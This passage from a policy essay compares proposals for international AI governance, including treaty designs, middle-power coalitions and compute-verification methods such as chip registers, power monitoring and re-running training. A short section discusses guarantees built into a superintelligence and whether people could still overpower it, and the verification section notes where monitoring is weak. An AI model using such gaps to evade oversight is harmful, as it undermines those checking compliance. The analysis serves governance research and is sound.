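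Some benefits are also hard to take back. A country that leaves the agreement keeps any chips or model weights it has received, whereas a provider can end access to an online service the same day. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that help the recipient but don't reward it for leaving. But the benefits that are easiest for the provider to withdraw are also the ones a cautious government least wants to depend on. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 gave every foreign customer a reason to consider the risk of losing access.

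Each member country would regulate its own companies and monitor the largest users of cloud computing for signs of frontier training. It would still set its own policy on models without dangerous capabilities. Experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections or evaluations, and members would review one another. A country that did not meet the requirements could be expelled and lose its supply of advanced chips and models.

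The United States and its allies would form the core of the agreement, since they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The United States would have to accept common rules for its companies and presumably pay a large share of the costs. O'Keefe expects the plan to work best if private companies do most of the development, because governments may regulate their own projects leniently. South Korea's planned frontier company would be a test of this, since the state may hold shares in it. He leaves open whether China should join, but says that its absence would seriously weaken the agreement if it built an independent chip industry.

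### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while people go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose this because they believe companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, which could lead to human extinction.

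One proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict some research, because better methods would let developers do more with the compute they were allowed. Authorities would locate existing chips, track new ones and move all but small groups of chips into monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that would begin with the United States and China and could later admit other members. They favour a small council because it could change the rules quickly. They also think neither government would trust the agreement unless it could check the other's compliance for itself.

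The halt would still have to cover everyone else. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A country such as South Korea could therefore undo the agreement without overtaking the United States.

A small country would give up a great deal. Switzerland could keep using Apertus but probably couldn't train a successor of the same size, because a model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after training on about 2.4 trillion word fragments, and developers now use several times that many. In return, the country might get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and help with its security. It would also be safer from other countries' superintelligence projects. That would be the main benefit if MIRI is right about the danger, but it would be worth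 little otherwise.

Inspectors would monitor companies through their chips, interviews with researchers, and reports from whistleblowers. Countries that did not join would lose access to chips and could face sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, the coalition would be prepared to disrupt an AI project directly.

Every part of this proposal depends on the great powers. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, that the United States would lose its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They still prefer an agreement to a race. Someone more worried about concentrated power might disagree, because two governments would control what everyone else could train while keeping the best existing models in their own countries.

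| | IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | IAIA and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Halt (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Several large markets | Main chip-supplying countries | The United States and its chip-making allies | The United States and China, then nearly everyone |
| What a small state gives | National rules, audits of its regulator | National rules, inspections, chip records | National rules, controls on exports | Large training runs, unmonitored clusters |
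| What it gets | Access to markets, help with monitoring | Advanced chips, help with research | Chips, models, possibly money | Permitted uses of AI, security |
| How a firm is reached | Home regulator, or the IAIO on request | Home regulator and agency inspectors | Home regulator | Monitoring of its chips and research |
| What happens to outsiders | Lose sales and perhaps chips | Receive few new advanced chips | Lose chips and advanced models | Sanctions, then disruption |
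| Where great-power consent is essential | Accepting a verdict on their own regulation | US export policy, inspections in the United States | US money and export policy | Everything |

### Can a leader end a race by sharing technology?

Countries that promise to share civilian technology under the NPT can also benefit from doing so. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager argue in *The IAEA Solution* that the leader in a technology race can sometimes end it by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous one.

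A simple version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows when such a deal is possible. Suppose that

- p is the laggard's chance of winning if it races,
- V is how much better winning is than losing, for either side,
- s is what the shared technology is worth to the laggard, and what sharing it costs the leader,
- r is what each side loses, through accidents and wasted research, if the laggard races.

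The laggard accepts if the technology is worth more than racing, so s > pV − r. The leader offers it if sharing costs less than being raced, so s < pV + r. Together these give

(s − r) / V < p < (s + r) / V

If s is 20, r is 10 and V is 100, a deal is possible when the laggard's chance of winning is between 10% and 30%. Below 10%, the leader has too little to fear to make a deal, and above 30%, the laggard would rather try to win. If V is only 50, the range is 20% to 60%, so even equal rivals could agree. The gap between rivals therefore matters more when the prize is large.

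A leader could offer money instead of sharing knowledge, but the laggard might not trust it to keep paying. As the leader pulled further ahead, the laggard would become less of a threat, and the leader would have less reason to pay. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise.

The argument applies better to China than to most small countries. Switzerland has almost no chance of winning a race to superintelligence, so the United States has little reason to offer it anything in return for staying out. When r is greater than s, though, the leader gains from sharing even with a country that is hopelessly behind, because sharing prevents accidents that country might cause. Otherwise, a small country may do best to bargain alongside stronger ones, as many did over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

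Sharing technology can also backfire. India used civilian nuclear help to build its first nuclear device, and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still debate whether the IAEA's regime has done more harm than good. The danger is greater with AI because its civilian and military uses overlap so much. For instance, methods for training a better chemistry model might also help someone develop a chemical weapon.

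Sharing too much can create a new competitor even if nobody intends to cheat. Some laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed* hold back only until they catch up, so help that closed the gap could lead to the use that the leader wanted to prevent. It is better to share methods for testing and securing models, since they make the recipient's systems safer without making them much more capable.

The two arguments for sharing conflict. O'Keefe wants a country that leaves the agreement to lose what it gained, but Stafford and Trager's bargain holds because the laggard keeps enough knowledge to threaten a race. A leader that gave only access it could cut off would be safer, but the laggard would be less sure that the access would last.

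### What exists so far

The existing international bodies can study and discuss AI but cannot regulate it. The UN General Assembly created two of them in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others, and first met in Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither can demand information from a company, inspect a data centre or punish a country.

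The network of national AI institutes has more technical skill. The United States hosted its first meeting in November 2024. Members include the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. The institutes compare their methods and test models together, which is roughly how Belfield's agency would begin. But the network cannot order a developer to provide a model, and AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release despite being a member. China is not a member.

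The American government objects in principle to international regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that progress depends on free citizens and independent nations, and that bureaucratic management and a fixation on "so-called existential risk" hinder it. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, the United States voted against it and called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority.

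This position has a reasonable basis. A global regulator might be slow, and governments that censor their own citizens would have a say in its rules. But the objection is stronger against some designs than others. The MIRI agreement would require the kind of central control that Kratsios rejects, while Trager and colleagues would leave regulation to national governments and could set up the IAIO outside the UN. O'Keefe also considers direct international regulation of companies infeasible for now. The US has also shown some willingness to cooperate on narrower terms in its talks with China.

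### A rich country that declines to join

Suppose a small, wealthy state hosts a data centre with 50,000 H100s. An American cloud company owns the centre and rents the chips to a start-up that wants to train a frontier model without safety tests. The chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The state likes the income and refuses to sign any agreement.

Under certification, member countries would refuse to import the start-up's model. This would matter a lot to a start-up that wanted to sell to European banks, but very little to one that planned to publish the weights or use the model internally.

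The Secure Chips Agreement would stop new chip deliveries. The owner could no longer upgrade and might press the state to join. But the existing chips would keep working, and two months is too short for them to become obsolete.

Chips for Peace would have the same effect on hardware and could also cut the state off from advanced foreign models, which its hospitals and companies might miss. The proposal's offers of aid would have little influence on the state, because it can pay for what it wants.

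Scher and colleagues would treat the data centre as a threat to everyone. With the United States and China on the same side, sanctions would be severe, and the coalition could disrupt the training run if the sanctions failed. Of the four designs, only this one has a direct way to stop the run if the owner and the state both refuse, but using it could start a conflict.

The quickest remedy would be for the US government to order the American owner to turn the start-up away. It could do this without a global agreement if American law gave it the power. If the owner came from the host state or another country outside the agreement, this remedy would be unavailable, and members would have to rely on trade restrictions, chip restrictions or force.

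The United States might also prefer to make a deal with the host country. CNAS (2025) advised it to keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to prevent them from overtaking it in compute. The UAE received licence exemptions a year later. Such deals can include strong security conditions, but a state that can get chips this way has little reason to admit international inspectors. The two proposed agreements that depend on chips would work only if the United States stopped offering non-members terms as good as members get.

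## Can smaller states build a regime without the United States and China?

The most detailed plans for governing AI worldwide all depend on the United States to act, such as by regulating its companies, controlling its exports or admitting inspectors. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to GZERO Media. Smaller states can wait for US policy to change or see how much they can do on their own.

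### The September call

On 21 September 2026, with world leaders gathering at the UN in New York, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and evaluations by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
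2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, which can't impose it on their competitors, so governments would still have to legislate. The text sets no limit on training and, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out, doesn't call outright for a slowdown.

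On the day of publication, the official list had 22 names: the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21, perhaps because it counts Finland twice.

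Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates signed. Besides the United States and China, Stanciuc lists the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced memory and processors, were not among the signatories either.

Two further meetings have followed. Leaders from 31 countries met online to discuss the call on 28 October, a date confirmed by Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Attending did not commit a government to anything. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested countries will now study how to make AI safer and what international mechanisms might help.

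On 9 November France launched a separate "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed it. France was the only one of the six governments that had not signed in September. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which counts seven companies rather than ten, says the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. It also reports that Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

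The Paris call has an advantage over the September one because two frontier developers have made promises that outsiders can hold them to. But neither text gives any government new power over companies.

### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Some researchers want middle powers to go much further. They argue that a country that cannot win a race to superintelligence currently has one main option, which they call the "Vassal's Wager". It allies itself with a great power and hopes that the winner will respect its independence. Even if the winner does, the ally has no control over whether the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. They therefore propose a binding agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which middle powers could start without the United States or China. It would work as follows:

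1. Governments sign, but the agreement takes effect only when the signatories have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then they can show that they are willing without antagonising anyone or paying for sanctions too weak to work.
2. Members accept a verification system such as the one that Scher and colleagues drafted, under which only members may run the more powerful AI hardware, and only under supervision.
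3. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
4. The agreement lists red lines for AI research and sets a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. All members act together, so that the target can't direct its retaliation at one of them.
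5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The September signatories fall well short of the conditions for starting. The 20 countries have about 15% of world GDP and 6% of the world's people, by a rough calculation from national statistics. Counting the whole EU, because the Commission's president signed, raises those shares to about 25% and 9%. Adding India would satisfy both conditions, but India signed neither call.

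The researchers claim that a growing coalition could eventually deter even the great powers. As more countries join, non-members lose more trade, which gives the next country a stronger reason to join. At some point, one great power could badly weaken the other by joining, and the one still outside would face the rest of the world alone.

They acknowledge that this depends on acting early. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an embargo costs a great power 5% of its GDP each year, and winning the race would bring it a gain worth two years' GDP. If superintelligence is ten years away and the country has a 10% chance of winning, it would pay half a year's GDP for a gamble worth a fifth of a year's GDP, so it would do better to stop. If superintelligence is two years away and the chance is 50%, the embargo costs only a tenth of a year's GDP and the gamble is worth a full year's, so the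 embargo would fail. The researchers propose relying on the right of self-defence in that situation, but threatening a nuclear power with force over a research project could cause the war that the agreement is meant to avoid.

One critic objects that Washington could approach members one at a time, offering each a trade deal or threatening it with tariffs, until enough of them left. The timing of sanctions doesn't prevent this, because sharing the cost of retaliation helps only the members who stay. A coalition that had barely reached 20% of world GDP would drop below that level if Germany, with about 4%, accepted an offer.

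The researchers call this a good point and admit that the first version of their proposal doesn't address it. They suggest severe penalties for members that leave. Ultimately they rely on the members' conviction, since a government that expects American superintelligence to end its independence, even in the best case, would be hard to tempt away.

Both answers have problems. Heavy penalties for leaving would also discourage countries from joining, especially those unsure about the danger. Strong enough conviction doesn't seem to exist yet, since the leaders who signed in September asked for tests and standards but not a halt. Conviction could also disappear at the next election.

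### Safety as a condition of sale

A less demanding option is for a coalition to admit AI products to its markets only if they meet safety standards. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies do this together, with "digital border measures" against uncertified AI agents. Each certified service would carry cryptographic proof of its origin, and payment systems could check for that proof. For example, a bank might refuse to pay an uncertified agent. This resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, except that the coalition would assess the services rather than the governments that oversee them.

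Conditional market access could make the existing race safer without adding a competitor. Developers cut precautions to reach the market sooner. If every seller has to pass the same tests, cutting precautions no longer brings an advantage in the countries that require the tests. As with that certification scheme, the main weakness is that the tests miss models that never go on sale there, such as those a company uses internally, supplies to its home country's military or publishes for free.

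*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a similar limit. Countries without a frontier developer can't regulate the creation of a model, but their markets can give them influence over how companies deploy models and what those companies must demonstrate. The paper also summarises the more pessimistic view of the policy writer Anton Leicht, that middle powers never had more than a marginal ability to constrain frontier development through domestic rules and that trying to do so is now counterproductive.

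Supporters can reply that they are regulating market entry, not development. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers this a fair legal point but notes that companies can't feasibly develop a separate product for each market. A strict entry rule therefore affects development in practice, and Washington may treat it as an attempt to control American companies. He thinks safety advocates in these countries should work on making deployment go well, which he considers neglected and achievable. A country could follow this advice and still set conditions of sale, such as a test of whether hospitals can use a model safely. His criticism applies mainly to rules that try to slow frontier AI development.

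### A joint developer

Middle powers could also pool their money and talent to build AI themselves. ECFR proposes a "capability club" led by the EU, with members such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. They would run joint research programmes, share access to their data centres and offer AI services to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese products. The research would favour unconventional methods, since the club couldn't outspend American companies on the usual ones. France and Germany took a first step in November 2025 by launching an initiative, backed by 30 leading researchers, to raise money for breakthroughs in such methods.

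A partnership appeals to smaller states because it would make their supply of AI more secure. It would guarantee members access to its own models and a say in how they are trained, according to Uppsala University (2026). But chips and electricity are harder to pool than researchers, because frontier training has needed more power in one place than any single European site can provide. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the EU plans seven "gigafactories" to help close the gap, and estimates that technological sovereignty needs at least €500 billion of investment. Five American companies together expect to spend more than that in 2026 alone.

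A joint developer can add a competitor, which conditions on market access do not. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a partnership that would reach the frontier and then keep up with it or even surpass it, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. In Gan's model of competing labs, adding a third lab made catastrophe considerably more likely. Uppsala University says a partnership would not favour safety by default, although it would let its members pursue goals other than beating commercial rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters by entering, but a joint developer would have to stay cautious under pressure from governments that had paid billions for results.

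A joint project would mean two fewer competitors if it replaced separate frontier developers in South Korea, Japan and the EU, but one more if they kept their national projects alongside it. ECFR's search for cheaper methods carries another risk. A method that cut training costs tenfold would help a middle power catch up, but once public, it would help everyone else too, including the least careful developers.

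A project with a different aim could avoid most of these problems. Brookings thinks the most realistic opening for middle powers is in physical and industrial AI, where they are already strong. But a joint model for factory robots would put little pressure on the companies racing to build superintelligence, and would provide little protection if those companies cut off access to their best general models.

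### Support in exchange for guarantees

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, advises middle powers against building frontier models. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks catching up would be very hard. It recommends that middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China and ask for something in return.

In the first stage of this plan, they would secure access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could do this by hosting data centres, investing in the leading developers, and using AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive for suppliers. Access alone might keep them prosperous, because AI creates value when combined with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.

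Middle powers that request access need a threat to back up the request. Forethought proposes that they threaten to turn to China and sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if Washington refuses. It admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. It also suggests that allies could later demand "kill switches" to let them disable American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

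The second stage applies if the United States pulls far ahead anyway. Middle powers would first ask for a pause, and would also ask that American superintelligence be built to refuse to attack them or interfere with their independence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers similar steps the United States could take, including writing other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for a model's behavior.

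Forethought acknowledges that this second stage would be difficult. A promise built into AI is binding only if the United States can't retrain the system, replace it or destroy the computers it runs on. That would mean permanently handing over military and political power to AI, which Americans might well consider insane. Other countries would also struggle to verify the promise. Besides inspecting the training run, they would have to judge whether people and other AI systems together could still overpower the system with the promise built in.

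The plan could make competition more dangerous even though it adds no new developer. New data centres and investment would speed up the American companies. If the threat to turn to China were carried out, Chinese developers would get better hardware and the race would become closer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows who is ahead, the leader takes fewer precautions if its lead is smaller. Forethought itself lists extreme competition among the possible downsides of strengthening middle powers. The benefits of strengthening them include more surviving democracies, some protection if the American political system fails, and the possibility that they would press for a slowdown.

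Leicht also prefers bargaining. In *Import Imperatives*, he warns against assuming that AI will be available from somewhere and against concluding that every country has to build its own. A government that followed this advice would seek reliable imports. It would then face less pressure to build a national competitor, but would find it harder to threaten its suppliers with strict rules.

### What could the members withhold?

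Smaller states' leverage over AI depends on whether they can withhold something that developers need, and whether they can bear the consequences of doing so. The Taipei Times (2026) mentions economic strengths such as the EU's large economy, Canadian energy, British finance, and the natural resources of Brazil and Australia, but these do not necessarily provide that leverage.

| What developers need | Who supplies it | Signed in September? | Cost of withholding it |
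|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, Germany | Yes | Lost exports, US retaliation against suppliers |
| Processors and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | No | A large share of their exports, possibly American military support |
| A rich market | EU | Commission and several members, but not France | Loss of AI services, US tariffs |
| Energy and minerals | Canada, Australia | Yes | Lost exports, US tariffs |
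| Independent testing | United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore only | Less access to models before release |

The Netherlands has strong leverage through ASML, but it would be awkward to use. ASML could stop selling and servicing its most advanced chipmaking machines, but its direct customers include TSMC and the Korean memory makers. Stopping would therefore first harm Taiwan and South Korea, which the coalition would need as members. ASML also makes key parts of its light sources at its plant in San Diego, and the US government could block their export.

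Expertise in testing AI gives smaller states a different kind of influence. Tran argues that when the great powers can't verify each other's claims about AI, countries such as South Korea and Singapore can mediate between them or certify their systems. This takes few resources and the great powers might welcome it, but it works only while both want a mediator.

Canada's trade dispute with the United States shows that at least one middle power will accept a large cost to protect its independence. After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, the United States put a 50% tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, GZERO Media reports. If trade stayed the same, the tariff would come to at least $10 billion a year. Canada responded with matching tariffs. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, said the American demands that ended the talks included limits on Canada's freedom to form new trade alliances.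 However, this dispute was over trade, where the harm was immediate and visible to voters.

The same government has been more accommodating on AI. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) says that Carney reportedly agreed in June that the United States could lead an AI coalition. Experts at the event it covers favoured a middle-power coalition because Canada didn't have enough leverage alone. One policy advocate there said that people working at American AI companies also wanted help from middle powers, because they doubted their own government would act in good faith. The claim is secondhand and its sources are anonymous, but it suggests that a coalition might find allies inside the companies it wanted to regulate.

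Other signatories have ties to Washington that they may not want to risk. Norway helped to start the September call, but in May it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply chains for AI, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative* (2026). The United Arab Emirates needs American permission to import advanced chips, and Washington could withdraw it if the Emirates joined a campaign against American developers. The G7, which includes the United States, offers a less confrontational way to cooperate. Its ministers agreed in October to work more closely on AI safety and to consider common methods for assessing risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

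Middle powers also make technology agreements with one another, mostly about building more of it. In February 2026 Canada and Norway agreed to explore expanding access to computing power and working together on frontier models with safety as a design principle. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* also says Norway will consider joining a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" to reduce dependence on others. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November, covers data centres and military AI, as well as exchanges between the two countries' testing institutes and talks on international rules.

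These agreements don't contradict the September call, which didn't include a halt to building. But countries have less incentive to hold back than to build, because two that share a data centre keep most of the benefit, while two that hold back make everyone slightly safer and may lose business to those that don't. Governments can therefore sincerely support restraint in New York and still spend money on capacity. If they later agreed to a strict limit on training, they would be giving up projects they had just paid for.

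### How large does a coalition have to be?

For a company, the answer depends mainly on how much it earns inside the coalition and how much it gains by staying out. Let m be the share of its worldwide profits that comes from member countries. Let x be the share of its profits elsewhere that it would lose by complying. Leaving aside the cost of compliance within the coalition, the company complies if

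m > x × (1 − m), which means m > x / (1 + x)

The table uses invented values of x to show how fast the required market grows.

| What the coalition demands | x | Share of profits it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers and incident reports | 1% | 1% |
| A short delay to every release | 5% | 5% |
| A delay long enough for rivals to overtake | 25% | 20% |
| A halt that wipes out profits elsewhere | 100% | 50% |
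| A halt that also forfeits a much larger future prize | 400% | 80% |

A small coalition can therefore obtain information and modest precautions, but a halt requires a coalition that controls most of the world's market. If AI profits were proportional to GDP, the September signatories and the rest of the EU would control about a quarter of them. Their true share is probably lower because American customers spend so much on AI, but it could still be enough to secure mandatory testing and reporting if France and the other EU members that didn't sign took part.

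A company's gain from staying out can also change. It falls when the company's rivals sell in the same markets, because a delay that applies to all of them gives none of them a lead. It rises if the company's home government punishes it for complying. The White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers. Refusing would have put them in conflict with the government that regulates almost everything they do, and a coalition would need a very large market to outweigh such a conflict.

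Each country that joins a coalition can make others willing to join, but this growth can stall. Suppose a coalition begins with 25% of the market. A country with another 10% will join any coalition larger than 20%, and a second country of the same size will join one larger than 30%. Both join, which brings the total to 45%. If the United States would join only a coalition with 60%, growth stops there. Lighter rules might lower the American requirement to 40%, and then the United States would join too.

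This is a reason to begin with demands that outsiders can easily accept. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers are more likely to succeed when they choose narrower issues. Shared incident reports and a common test before release would be narrow enough to try. Even these would be hard to impose on a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and earns little from customers in Europe.

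## What could monitors and inspectors detect?

A coalition that asks only for tests and incident reports still has to find out whether developers comply. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this work into four checks:

- Did the developer train and run its models in the way it declared?
- Do those models have the properties it claims, such as a passing score on a safety test?
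- Did the chips in known data centres do any undeclared work?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

Anyone trying to cheat will target the weakest check, so strengthening the others doesn't help much. For small developers, the weakest check is usually the one for finding computing clusters, because a small cluster is easy to overlook.

Inspectors could draw on six kinds of evidence. The readiness column is based on Ansari, who rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms, and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

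| Evidence | What it can show | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought chips and where they went | Trade data now, a shared register fairly soon | Customers and expansion plans |
| Power use and satellite images | Where large data centres are, and roughly how large | Now, for large sites | Little about models |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Now | Capacity, layout and security |
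| Devices in or beside the chips | What the chips computed | Years away for use between rivals | Potentially everything, unless the design hides it |
| Re-running samples of training | Whether declared training happened as described | Research stage | Weights, code and data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Purposes, hidden sites, secret research | Now, with unknown reliability | Whatever the person knows |

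### From the factory to the power meter

Sales records are a good place to start because few companies make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register and custody records that follow chips from production to the user. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a government would have 120 days to list the location, type and serial numbers of its chip clusters. It would then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

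A register shows who has a chip but not how they are using it. It would also be incomplete from the start, because owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to report their serial numbers. Border guards cannot detect chips the way they can detect nuclear material, because chips are not radioactive.

Electricity use makes large data centres easier to find than small clusters. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. A site with 100,000 of them draws 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can also photograph the buildings and pick up their heat. A cluster of 16 draws about 22 kilowatts, the same as one powerful electric car charger.

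Even a large training run may use only a modest amount of power. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and used 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures that Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than many factories use.

Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Cloud companies have better data, because they can see network traffic and chip activity as well. Software using such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the customers weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are.

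### Inside the building

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and install seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin immediately, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Similar methods are already used at nuclear sites. The IAEA monitors sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

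For undeclared sites, Scher and colleagues borrow the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that suspected a secret cluster would ask the agreement's executive council for a visit. If all the council's members agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the building, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such visits a year. Since the council would begin with only the United States and China as members, either could block a visit to its own territory or an ally's, while a country allied with neither, such as Switzerland, would have no such protection.

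A room full of chips looks much the same whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. One way to tell the difference is to check how the chips' time was used. The operator declares what every chip did, and inspectors confirm as much of this as they can and then calculate whether the unconfirmed time would be enough for a violation.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, at about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. If inspectors confirm how 95% of those chip-hours were used, the remaining 5% is enough for 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They could rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at that site, but not one above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Ruling out a run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins, would require accounting for 99.97% of the chip-hours. This is one reason Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for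 several months.

### Devices that watch the chips

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to learn what chips have been used for. Security features inside a chip could log traces of its work. A separate device could intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the operator's declaration. Sensors could measure power use and similar signals to estimate how much work the chips did in total. Inspectors could add some versions of the interception devices and sensors to existing chips, which is a large advantage because replacing the world's chips would take years. Location checks are closer to ready, but they show only where a chip is.

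Baker and colleagues think it will probably be possible to circumvent all three methods until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari explains that the security features on an H100 protect cloud customers from one another. These features were not designed to stop an owner who physically possesses the chip from deceiving an inspector.

Opinions differ on how long better devices would take to develop. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Ansari judges that such devices still need research, and quotes their designers as saying that early versions may have to compromise on security.

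The devices may not have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that it is enough if tampering costs a company more than compliance would, and if a government that tampers leaves traces for inspectors to find. A government laboratory might alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. The larger danger is a flaw introduced during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

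A simpler option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange very large updates, while serving a model to users mostly involves sending out text. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else, so they can serve customers but can't efficiently join a larger training run. This would work better for a rule about frontier models than for MIRI's, because 128 H100s in a well-run job would take six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP but only about seven months to reach 10²⁴.

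### Re-running part of the work

A developer's training records could be false, and repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Inspectors could check samples instead:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and keeps the code and data it used between saves.
2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each save, so that nobody can change the records later without detection.
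3. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random and run them again.
4. They compare the results with the saved weights, allowing for small rounding differences.

If a fraction f of the intervals is false and inspectors re-run k of them, they pick at least one false interval with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

Checking 20 randomly chosen intervals gives an 88% chance of finding at least one false interval if a tenth of them are false, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred is. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is divided into 10,000 equal intervals, checking 20 takes 2 × 10²² FLOP (0.2% of the total), or six days on a hundred H100s.

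The formula assumes that re-running a falsely reported interval always exposes it, which nobody has shown. Ansari notes that existing schemes lack a proof of security, and Baker and colleagues list the detection of fabricated code and data among the unsolved problems. Accurate records of one run also don't rule out a second, undeclared run, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips' time.

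Re-running the work requires the weights, code and data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but they call this "a tall order". Such an arrangement would be easier between a start-up and its own regulator than between the United States and China.

### People who know

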